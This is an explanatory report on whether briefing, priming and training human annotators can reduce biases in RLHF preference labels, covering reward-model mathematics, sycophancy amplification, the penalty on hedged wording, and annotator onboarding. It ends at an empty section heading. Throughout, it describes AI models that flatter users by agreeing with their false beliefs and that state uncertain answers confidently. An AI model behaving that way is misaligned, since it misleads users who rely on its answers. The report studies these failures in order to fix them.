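# Briefing, priming and training annotators to reduce bias in AI feedback

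## How annotators' judgements reach a model, and what an intervention tries to change

Companies that build chatbots pay annotators to label, rate or compare items, such as chatbot answers, so that developers can use the results to train or evaluate a model. A preference label records which of two answers an annotator judged better. Developers use large numbers of these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model to produce outputs that people, or a statistical model that predicts their ratings, rate highly.

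Annotators' labels reflect their shared habits. If most annotators favour flattering answers, or answers that never admit doubt, training pushes the model towards such answers. An obvious remedy is to tell annotators about the bias, remind them of it or train them out of it. This takes little effort compared with redesigning the training method. Whether it helps depends on how the intervention changes annotators' judgement and what happens to their labels afterwards.

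### From one label to a trained model

In an invented example, a user writes, "New York is further north than Rome, right?" and the model produces two replies. Reply A agrees, while reply B corrects the user, since Rome is about one degree further north. The annotator thinks of New York's cold winters and picks A.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the usual pipeline. The developer first fine-tunes the language model on curated examples of good replies. Annotators then compare replies, and the developer uses their judgements to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a question and a reply and returns a single score. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The annotators' judgements affect this last step only through the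 reward model's scores.

To turn clicks into scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If the replies have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a wider gap pushes it towards 0 or 1. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to both replies changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted win rates line up with the human ones, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. One can therefore run the formula backwards. Suppose 55% of annotators pick the wrong reply about Rome and 45% the right one.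 A reward model that fits this pair exactly will have the gap

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right) \approx 0.20$$

in favour of the error.

The last stage of training can turn a slight preference among annotators into a strong one in the model. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through, optimisation multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$, where λ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting point. Suppose the gap $r_A - r_B$ is 0.20 and the model starts by giving each reply half the time. With λ at 1, it ends up at 55 to 45, the same split as the annotators. With λ at 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, and the model gives A, the wrong reply, 88% of the time. Both values of λ are illustrative, and real training only approximates this optimum.

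*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested part of this chain. For each question in which the user expressed a false belief, the researchers generated 64 sycophantic replies, which agreed with the belief, and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The sycophantic replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model draft several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more drafts made the chosen reply more sycophantic on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where they favoured correction. The experiment used existing reward models, so it supports the step from reward to behaviour. For the step from labels to reward, the paper relies on a mathematical proof under idealised conditions.

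In that proof, the average lean of the reward depends on the average of the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), across comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting reply, where p is the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing one. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer the agreeing reply in nine out of ten comparisons, and 95% prefer the correction in the tenth. Each of the nine contributes +0.20 and the tenth contributes −2.94, for an average of about −0.11. The reward therefore favours correction overall, even though most annotators preferred agreement in nine of the ten comparisons. An intervention that makes annotators nearly unanimous on a few flagrant cases might thus improve the model more than one that slightly shifts their preferences on many mild ones.

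The Bradley-Terry model is a convenience, and *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions against reading it as a claim that human values really are a single number. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways it breaks down. People's preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and annotators differ from one another. A 55 to 45 split in favour of the wrong reply could mean that every annotator leans slightly towards it, or that 55% of annotators have their geography wrong and the rest have it right. These two situations call for different remedies, but paired choices alone cannot show which one applies.

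### Why extra annotators do not cure a shared error

Some annotation errors are accidents, such as misreading a word or clicking the wrong button, and these largely cancel out across thousands of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which random noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels. The scaling trend under study still held, though the data fit it slightly less closely.

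A systematic bias is an error that annotators share and that points the same way. Suppose each annotator, judging independently, has a 0.6 probability of picking the wrong reply about Rome. A developer who asks three people and takes the majority gets the wrong reply with probability

$$3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 + 0.6^3 = 0.648$$

If each annotator is independently right with probability 0.4, a majority vote is wrong 64.8% of the time with three annotators, 73.3% with nine and about 98% with 101. If that probability is 0.6, the error rates fall to 35.2%, 26.7% and about 2%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, and Irving and Askell point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that majority votes can therefore make weakly bad judgements worse.

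A bias that affects only some annotators can still shift the overall preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that annotators worn down by distressing material give biased labels. They have not yet tested this, but their arithmetic applies to any cause of bias. If annotators produce 20% of the labels under a condition that moves their preferences by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves by 3 points, and buying more labels does not reduce the shift. Agreement between annotators, the usual check on quality, does not protect against this either, because people who share a bias agree with one another.

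This is why the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, has put human error on its research agenda. In the institute's paper *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues count "biased and context-sensitive judgement" among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. They reason that human judgements enter at every stage of training and auditing, while AI systems increasingly work beyond what an unaided person can check. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists eight example problems under systematic human error, including weighting labels by the annotator's confidence, pooling several people's answers, letting annotators discuss, and giving them AI assistants. None of the eight is about teaching annotators to notice their own biases, although Irving and Askell, whom the agenda recommends as reading, asked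 in 2019 whether people can be trained as better judges.

### What an intervention can change

Briefing means written or spoken instructions before the work starts, for instance a guideline that a reply must not endorse a false claim to please the user. Training adds practice: annotators label trial items, find out where they went wrong and why, and try again before the real labelling begins. Priming puts information or an example in front of them just before or during a judgement so that they take it into account. A line above the two replies might give the latitudes of both cities. (Psychologists often use the word for influences that people do not notice; here the annotator sees the material openly.)

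An awareness reminder is a message that names a bias, such as "People tend to prefer replies that agree with the user," and asks annotators to guard against it. It gives no facts about the subject of the question. A developer can also change the task instead of the annotators, for example by hiding the user's opinion or by asking whether the claim is true before asking which reply is better.

In practice these overlap, since a reminder can sit in the briefing or appear on every screen. The annotator's reason for choosing badly matters more, and Shapira and colleagues suggest two possibilities. The annotator may know where Rome is and still find the agreeing reply kinder, or may share the user's mistake. A reminder about flattery could help in the first case, but an annotator who shares the mistake needs the correct information. The researchers also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse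 when the person who wrote the question also labels the replies, in which case the natural fix would be to change the task by giving the labelling to somebody else.

They write that removing human bias at the source is "often infeasible", and propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies instead. But they ran no experiment on annotators, so their claim about removing bias is an assumption, which experiments on briefing, reminders and training test.

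### When a lower threshold passes for better judgement

If a warning changes the labels, the annotators may have become better at telling good items from bad, or just more willing to give a certain label to everything. Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory, which *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies to people who decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules. In this theory, a labeller flags an item when the evidence for the label passes a threshold. Discrimination is the ability to tell items that deserve the label from items that do not. A criterion shift is a change in the threshold, which makes people more or less likely to give the label whether or not an item deserves it.

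Both quantities come from two rates: the hit rate H, the share of deserving items that people flag, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of undeserving items that they flag. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(FA)\bigr)$$

A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means a readier hand with the label.

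An invented spam example shows how easily one can be mistaken for the other. Labellers at first flag 69% of spam and 31% of legitimate mail. Their employer then warns them that spam is getting through.

| | Spam flagged | Legitimate mail flagged | d′ | c | Accuracy if 80% of mail is spam | Accuracy if 20% is spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| After a warning | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 77% | 57% |
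| After training that works | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

After the warning, the labellers catch far more spam but are no better at telling it from non-spam. Their accuracy still rises by eight points because the test set contains a lot of spam. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which concerns an AI model that grades damaged buildings, makes the same point about benchmarks in which dangerous buildings are common.

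Real training programmes have this problem. Bad News is an online game meant to teach players to recognise fake news. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a preregistered study with Indian participants, found no significant gain in telling true headlines from false ones. Most earlier studies had found none either, and a pooled re-analysis of them had found that players became more sceptical of headlines in general. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* warns that, with some mixes of headlines, this scepticism alone could look like a benefit. The theory is a good guard against the specific mistake of counting hits and ignoring false alarms, but *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) notes that it copes poorly with conceptual judgements and with material that changes over time.

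The same mistake can affect preference labels. An annotator who has just read a reminder about flattery may start to mark down every reply that agrees with the user. This helps when the user is wrong about Rome, but it penalises correct replies when the user is right.

### Three questions for every experiment

Comparing annotators who received the intervention with annotators who did not will usually show whether it changed the labels. A clear finding of no change is informative, but a change could fit either of the lower two rows of the spam table.

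Checking whether annotators' judgements moved towards a defensible standard requires having one. An atlas provides a standard for a question about Rome and New York, but nothing does for advice on whether to leave a job. Irving and Askell point out that developers could train directly on a source of truth where one exists, and that where none exists, nobody can measure whether the judge was right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that people find hard to supervise, so approval cannot serve as the standard. In its version of the problem, UK AISI assumes that outputs have a quality one could know in theory, which is workable for computer code but much less so for matters of taste.

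Researchers have some partial ways around this. They can test people on questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the annotator does not, and hope that the skill carries over. They can also check whether judgements change with a feature that should make no difference. Irving and Askell cite an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers and varied only whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. Nobody knew which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the decision should not depend on the name. Or researchers can use as their standard what annotators would conclude with more time, more knowledge and their biases pointed out. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, but it risks being circular. If the researcher points out a bias and then treats the changed answer as the considered one,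 the intervention succeeds by definition.

*Did the trained model improve?* Better labels may not produce a better model. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the effect of optimisation shrinks towards zero when the model hardly ever produces one of the two kinds of reply, because there is little for the reward to select from. Small improvements in the labels can also have a large effect on the model. The model with λ at 0.1 gave the wrong reply about Rome 88% of the time. If a briefing reduces the share of annotators who prefer that reply from 55% to 52%, the figure falls to 69%. But the same briefing might make annotators suspicious of agreement in general. If 55% of them then prefer the reply that contradicts a user who correctly says that Rome is further north, the same arithmetic implies that the model will contradict this true statement 88% of the time.

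## The bias against uncertain wording in preference data

People who are unsure usually say so, with phrases such as "I think it's" or "I'm not sure, but". A chatbot that did this at the right moments would show users which answers to check. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots seldom do, and traced this to a bias against uncertain wording among the annotators whose preferences shape the training. They proposed teaching annotators to notice the bias.

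They call wording that expresses uncertainty a "weakener" (linguists also call this a "hedge") and wording that expresses certainty, such as "I'm certain that", a "strengthener". An answer with neither is a "plain statement".

### Finding doubt in text

To see how chatbots word their confidence, the researchers put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from 2023, using 49 different instructions, many of which asked the model to state how certain it was. They noted phrases in the answers that conveyed certainty (strengtheners) or doubt (weakeners) and wrote text-matching patterns to find them automatically. They then checked a random sample of 100 by hand and revised the patterns. They went through the whole process six times before accuracy passed 90%. The final list had 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners.

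When not asked to state their certainty, the models used such a phrase in only about 5% of answers. Across the other instructions, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Answers with a strengthener were correct 53% of the time and those with a weakener 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but a user who believed every answer with a strengthener would have been wrong nearly half the time.

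The patterns match phrases regardless of their meaning. The second most common weakener in the chatbots' output was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which often isn't followed by an answer. In a summary of a family quarrel, "I don't know" might express the narrator's doubts rather than the summariser's. Zhou and colleagues warn that other researchers may need to adapt the patterns for different kinds of text.

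### The counts in four datasets

The researchers next looked at four public datasets used to train a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Two come from OpenAI (answers to questions, and summaries), one from Anthropic (dialogues about being helpful and harmless), and one, "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", from a developer known as Dahoas. Each entry pairs a chosen text with a rejected one.

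| | Chosen texts that contain it | Rejected texts that contain it | Of all texts that contain it, share on the chosen side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. A marker unrelated to the choice would score 50% there, and both kinds score slightly less. Zhou and colleagues had expected strengtheners to be more common in the chosen texts but found the reverse. When they compared texts pairwise, plain text won 9% more often than strengthened text. Weakened text won 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than strengthened text. They concluded that annotators penalise doubt but don't favour certainty.

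The counts support the first half of this conclusion well. The support for the second half is weaker, because strengtheners and weakeners do equally badly against plain text, which could also happen if annotators dislike any remark about how sure the writer is. Only the direct comparison between strengtheners and weakeners is evidence of a bias against doubt in particular.

The three results are also hard to place on one scale. If plain text beats strengthened text by 9% and strengthened text beats weakened text by 8%, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that plain text will beat weakened text by about 17%, but the measured figure is 9%. The three comparisons probably involve texts on different subjects and of different quality, in which case something besides the wording affects the choices.

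### What the reward model and the readers did with a hedge

Zhou and colleagues also tested the OpenAssistant reward model directly. They gave it 183 question-and-answer pairs, with questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" and responses in 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

The scores fit the dataset result better than they fit the paper's description of a bias towards certainty. Adding a strengthener to a plain answer lowered its score by 3.2 points, more than the 2.7 points that separate strengtheners from weakeners. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the average scores imply that plain statements would beat strengtheners 96% of the time and that strengtheners would beat weakeners 94% of the time, whereas the labels used to train this reward model were split almost evenly. Short answers about capital cities are unlike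 most of the training texts, so this contrast does not measure how much the reward model amplified its labels. It does mean that readers cannot infer the annotators' preferences from the reward model's scores.

Finished language models moved in the same direction. Base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 produced more weakeners than strengtheners, and the versions with RLHF produced more strengtheners. This is consistent with annotators not favouring strengtheners in general, because most of the instructions asked for an expression of certainty or doubt. That largely ruled out plain statements, and the labels favour strengtheners over weakeners.

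Readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. In a game, 25 participants saw trivia questions about the capitals of little-known countries and the opening words of an answer from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". Without seeing the answer itself, they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look it up later. They relied on Marvin 89% of the time when the opening expressed certainty (a strengthener), 86% when it was a plain statement and 10% when it expressed doubt (a weakener). Penalizing doubt can therefore mislead users even if annotators don't favor expressions of certainty. When training removes the hedge from an uncertain answer, it leaves a plain statement, which people trust almost as much as "I'm certain".

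The 10% figure doesn't show prejudice, since looking something up is the sensible response to "I'm not sure". Three further groups of 25 participants played 50 rounds with complete answers and feedback, and Marvin was wrong half the time. In the first group, strengtheners always came with correct answers and weakeners with wrong ones, and participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In the second, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds, and only 86% of the time once the wording became reliable. The third group saw five hedged correct answers instead, and went from 66% to 98%. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who were not trying, which probably raised all of these numbers. The results suggest that hedges help readers when they track accuracy,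 and that unwarranted confidence harms readers' decisions for longer than unwarranted doubt does.

### Would a fair annotator produce the same gap?

Writers and models hedge when they know less, and nobody assigned the hedges in the four datasets at random, so hedged answers may lose because they are worse.

The exam results indicate roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose annotators ignore wording, pick the correct answer when only one of the two is correct, and toss a coin otherwise. If strengthened answers are right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, the strengthened answer is the only correct one in 0.53 × 0.68 = 36% of pairs, and the hedged answer in 0.32 × 0.47 = 15%. Including the coin tosses, these annotators choose the strengthened answer 60.5% of the time.

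Annotators with no bias would therefore produce a gap of 21 points, compared with the 8% in the real labels. This doesn't estimate what fair labels would have looked like, because the datasets contain other kinds of text and real annotators often cannot tell which answer is right. But differences in quality could explain the whole gap in the real labels, and could even hide a bias in favour of hedges.

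Non-answers add to the problem. If some of the weakeners mark refusals, annotators had good reason to reject them.

In a later study, dataset counts and a controlled comparison gave opposite results about technical jargon. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) counted jargon in the training data of a popular family of reward models. Where only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen that one 54.4% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite responses so that two versions differed mainly in their jargon, and asked people to choose between them. People chose the version heavy in jargon only about 21% of the time. The judges and questions were different, so the contrast is not exact, but anyone who had looked only at the dataset would have concluded that people like jargon.

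Zhou and colleagues describe all four datasets as human-annotated, but they do not explain who or what decided which text was better in the "synthetic" dataset from Dahoas. If its maker treated one model's texts as the chosen ones and another's as the rejected ones, part of the measured "human" bias would be a difference in style between two models. Readers cannot check whether the gap remains without that dataset, because Zhou and colleagues give only one pooled figure for each marker.

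Out of 10,000 pairs, about 502 rejected texts and 447 chosen texts contain a weakener, a difference of 55. A detector with an error rate of several percent could create or hide a gap this small if its errors fell unevenly between chosen and rejected texts. But training could also amplify a small gap. If we read the 8% as a split of 54 to 46, the idealised version of RLHF with a penalty strength of 0.1 turns it into roughly 83 to 17.

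On this evidence, hedged texts lose slightly more often than they win. Whether they lose because of the hedge is open.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) came closer to varying only the tone. They asked several language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under different instructions. One instruction called for answers in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another for authoritative and persuasive ones. Among crowdworkers who had not seen the instructions, one group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive each text sounded. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true rates.

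The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without a tone instruction, whereas the researchers found fewer. (The cautious texts tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be false.) Unlike the dataset counts, this comparison checks the annotators' judgements against an outside standard, and it finds that their mistakes vary with the tone. But the researchers knew what they were testing when they set that standard, and they concede that it is not strictly unbiased.

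The study compares error rates, so it doesn't measure how well crowdworkers could tell true statements from false ones. They came closer to the true number of errors in cautious texts, but perhaps only because the hesitant tone made them suspicious of true statements as well as false ones.

Assertiveness also correlated with higher quality ratings (0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run either way, since better answers may sound more assertive. The refusals show how hard it is to separate tone from content. The instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and in a separate part of the study, refusing to answer lowered the overall rating more than any other fault. The researchers therefore left refusals out of the error comparison. The counts in the four preference datasets were not corrected in this way.

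The crowdworkers had first read definitions of each error type, including an instruction to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms, whatever the user had asked. Some of the texts they rated were answers to a completely different request. This made the texts irrelevant but no less accurate, yet the crowdworkers marked them as less factual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a first impression that influences all their other judgements. The definitions did not prevent this error, but without a comparison group that hadn't read them, we cannot tell whether they helped at all.

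### Reward models since 2024

The dataset counts cannot isolate the effect of expressed confidence on people's choices, but later researchers could isolate it in reward models by changing only the confidence expressed with an answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score out of ten to existing answers, drawn at random from either 7 to 10 or 0 to 3. The reward models they tested consistently scored an answer higher when it came with the higher number, whether annotators had originally chosen or rejected that answer.

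They tried two repairs. One fine-tunes the reward model on copies of answers with high and low scores attached, so that high confidence earns more on a chosen answer and less on a rejected one. The other leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output during the final stage of training:

$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \Delta)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward for the answer with its confidence score removed, Δ is a running average of recent rewards, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is set to 2. Suppose the average is 1. A good answer with a reward of 3 rises to 4.6 if the model states 90% confidence and falls to 1.8 if it states 20%. A poor answer with a reward of −1 falls to −2.6 at 90% confidence and rises to 0.2 at 20%. The model therefore gets the most reward by stating high confidence only when its answer is good.

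Both methods brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy than standard training did. On one set of school mathematics problems, fine-tuning the reward model cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Neither method needs new labels, but this is also a weakness, because they count an answer as good if annotators chose it or if a reward model trained on annotators' choices scored it above average. If annotators had rejected correct answers for sounding hesitant, both methods would preserve that mistake. The confidence they adjust is also a number at the end of an answer, which is different from a hedge within a sentence.

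Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on hedged wording, including the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study. Each answer began either "The answer is..." or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". They proposed that a sound reward model, when it can answer the question itself, should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one.

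The models departed widely from this ranking. When the correct answer was hedged, the OpenAssistant model placed it above a wrong answer 9.4 percentage points less often. For the four newer models, the drop ranged from 22.6 to 30.6 points. One of these, which led a public leaderboard of reward models at the time, scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated directly in only 2.4% of cases on a broad set of exam questions.

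So reward models still penalise hedged wording, and the newer ones did so more heavily in this test. Some of the difference may reflect ability, because the older model performed at chance on the mathematics problems and so had less accuracy to lose. Its behaviour also depended strongly on the material. In the 2024 probe, its average scores for plain and hedged answers differed by almost six points. In this test, it scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version 49% to 79% of the time, depending on the benchmark and on whether it had ranked the answers correctly without a hedge.

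Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty without new human labels. They calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal activity on hedged answers and on direct ones, then subtracted that component before the model computed its score. The penalty shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, while average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

Their standard is a theoretical ranking, though, so the test does not show whether reward models penalise doubt more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues did compare reward models with people, using controlled rewrites and three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models picked the longer version 60% of the time, against 34% for people, and the jargon-heavy version 48% of the time, against 21%. They also favoured vague responses much more than people did. In the flattery comparison,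 reward models chose the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but AI judges (language models that compare outputs in place of a person) chose it far more often.

The "fog" in the study's title refers to vagueness, which there means listing many broad points without detail. Its example, "Exercise helps with weight, supports health, and enhances well-being", expresses no doubt. The result therefore does not show that reward models penalise uncertainty more than people do. Read together with the work of Fein and colleagues, it suggests that some reward models may favour an answer that avoids specifics over one that makes a specific claim and admits it could be wrong.

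### The proposal to train and prime annotators

Zhou and colleagues list annotator training among several possible remedies, along with adding more hedged examples to the data and using their phrase patterns to screen datasets. They write that annotators could receive training and priming to be "cognizant of potential biases (e.g., biases against uncertainty)". They cite one study for training and one for priming, neither of which concerned uncertain wording. In the 2021 training study, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues taught evaluators to tell human from machine text. In the 2019 priming study, Maarten Sap (also a co-author of the 2024 paper) and colleagues told annotators about a writer's dialect before they rated offensiveness.

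Zhou and colleagues made the proposal in one sentence and did not test it. Hosking and colleagues had already suggested "trained and incentivized annotators" as a partial remedy, also without testing it. The three later studies of reward models changed the models but not the instructions to annotators.

The content of such training is less obvious than the proposal implies. Fein and colleagues rank a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, and a hedged correct answer slightly below a confident correct one. Annotators can apply this ranking only if they know which answers are correct. If they mark down hedged answers because they dislike hesitation, a reminder might be enough. But the findings of Hosking and colleagues suggest that many instead rely on a confident tone rather than check facts. Checking takes effort, and the annotators in that study agreed less on factual errors than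 on any other kind. A warning about tone would discourage this shortcut without giving annotators another way to judge correctness.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using their phrase patterns to evaluate whether an intervention worked, presumably by checking whether weakeners become as common in chosen texts as in rejected ones. But annotators could pass that test by favouring hedges indiscriminately. For example, Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania, but an annotator who has taken the warning seriously might well prefer "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" to "It's Nouakchott". That choice would narrow the gap in the dataset but make the label worse.

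## Written guidelines and onboarding in preference labelling

AI developers already brief and train annotators, usually to apply the developer's criteria rather than to warn them about a bias. A warning about hedges would rely on the same tools: written rules, worked examples, practice with feedback and an entry test. Existing practice is therefore a reasonable guide to how the proposal by Zhou and colleagues might work.

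### How OpenAI coached its annotators

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI project in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. In an earlier project, annotators had liked summaries that researchers thought were fairly poor. To avoid a repeat, the researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early annotators, and then wrote the instructions. New annotators went through paid training, and for some pairs they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough. They kept coaching these annotators through a chat room, office hours and occasional video calls, and fired the lowest performers.

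The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no firm rules for trading one quality against another, a skill annotators were to "pick up through practice and feedback". This part of the standard was therefore unwritten and existed only in the researchers' own choices.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The researchers looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, both on which texts were sensitive and on which replies were better, though they treated this cutoff as flexible. They also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts.

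OpenAI told these annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluations. An annotator who preferred a useful-looking reply to a more accurate one in the training data might have been following the rules, in which case a reminder about bias would not fix the problem.

The published excerpt of the evaluation instructions warns against "overly long or rambling answers" and false claims. Its only example of uncertain wording is the reply "It's not totally clear" to the question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" The excerpt rightly tells annotators not to accept this reply, because she never went to jail and a truthful reply would correct the premise. But it has no example of a reply that is right to express doubt, so an annotator could conclude that doubt is generally a fault.

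*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) summarises developers' common criteria as "helpful, honest and harmless", where honesty includes expressing an appropriate level of uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead of honesty because they could not compare a model's output with its beliefs. Annotators face the same obstacle. They can look up the capital of Mauritania, but they often cannot tell whether a hedge was warranted, because a single reply does not show how sure the model had reason to be.

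### Entry tests and personal opinions in newer projects

Several newer projects test annotators against expert answers before letting them use their own judgement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared long research reports. Each first labelled 20 practice pairs and had to match at least 80% of the answers the researchers had settled on after long discussion. The researchers set no fixed weights for the criteria because they wanted to learn how people trade them off. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on image preferences, required annotators to match professional artists' labels on 16 of 20 pairs. It also imposed no fixed standard afterwards.

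*PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes more coaching. Candidates received individual reports on their errors and joined group debriefings, and only those who agreed with expert labels often enough went on to real labelling.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instructed its 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to follow their own opinions instead of an external rubric. They could still ask questions about the task during a training phase.

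In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators could consult search engines and leading chatbots, under guidelines that varied with the type of task and how controversial it was. If an annotator could not decide which reply was better, the developers discarded the pair. Letting annotators look things up addresses the problem Hosking and colleagues found, because they have less need to rely on a reply's confident tone. But consulting chatbots may also bring the biases of AI judges, such as a preference for agreeable answers, into nominally human labels.

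### What agreement figures can show

Developers often judge this kind of work by how often annotators agree. In the summarisation project, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one type of comparison, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, though the margins of error overlap. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and was about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Discussion increased their agreement, but agreement does not measure whether they chose the better summary.

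The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that OpenAI hired without the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Selecting people who agreed with the researchers therefore did not produce an unusually uniform group. Anthropic was more hands-off in 2022. It mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement (Coyne 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). Lodoen and Orchard put agreement at Anthropic at 63%, but the tasks differed, so the gap is weak evidence about coaching.

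Raw percentages can also mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In one check from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that remember users' preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of judgements. But they gave almost everything the same label, so the rate expected by chance was 97.77% and kappa was −0.01.

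Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared bias. If two annotators always reject the hedged answer, and that answer appears equally often on the left and right, they agree on every pair and kappa is 1, even if neither has checked any facts.

Entry tests can select for such a bias. Suppose that, in a test of 20 pairs with a pass mark of 16 (the format used in *HPSv3*), the researchers wrongly preferred a confident answer in four pairs. A candidate who shares their bias matches them on all four, while an unbiased candidate matches them on none. If both agree with the researchers 90% of the time on the other 16 pairs, the biased candidate has a 98% chance of passing and the unbiased one a 19% chance. Coaching could have a milder form of the same effect, because an annotator who learns which answer the researchers chose, and why, picks up their mistakes along with their standards.

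High agreement between AI judges also may not mean that they are accurate. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time and AI judges more than 90%. The AI judges may be more accurate, or they may agree more because their training was similar.

Some evidence also suggests that selecting annotators for agreement does not help the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues left out the annotators who agreed least with others and found no benefit. Their project also shows that a reward model can depart from annotators' preferences. Annotators made small edits to improve summaries, and the researchers tested whether other people and the reward models preferred the edited versions. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time and the larger reward model only 62.6%. The instructions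 had asked for concision, but the reward model still leaned towards length.

### Do guidelines change the labels?

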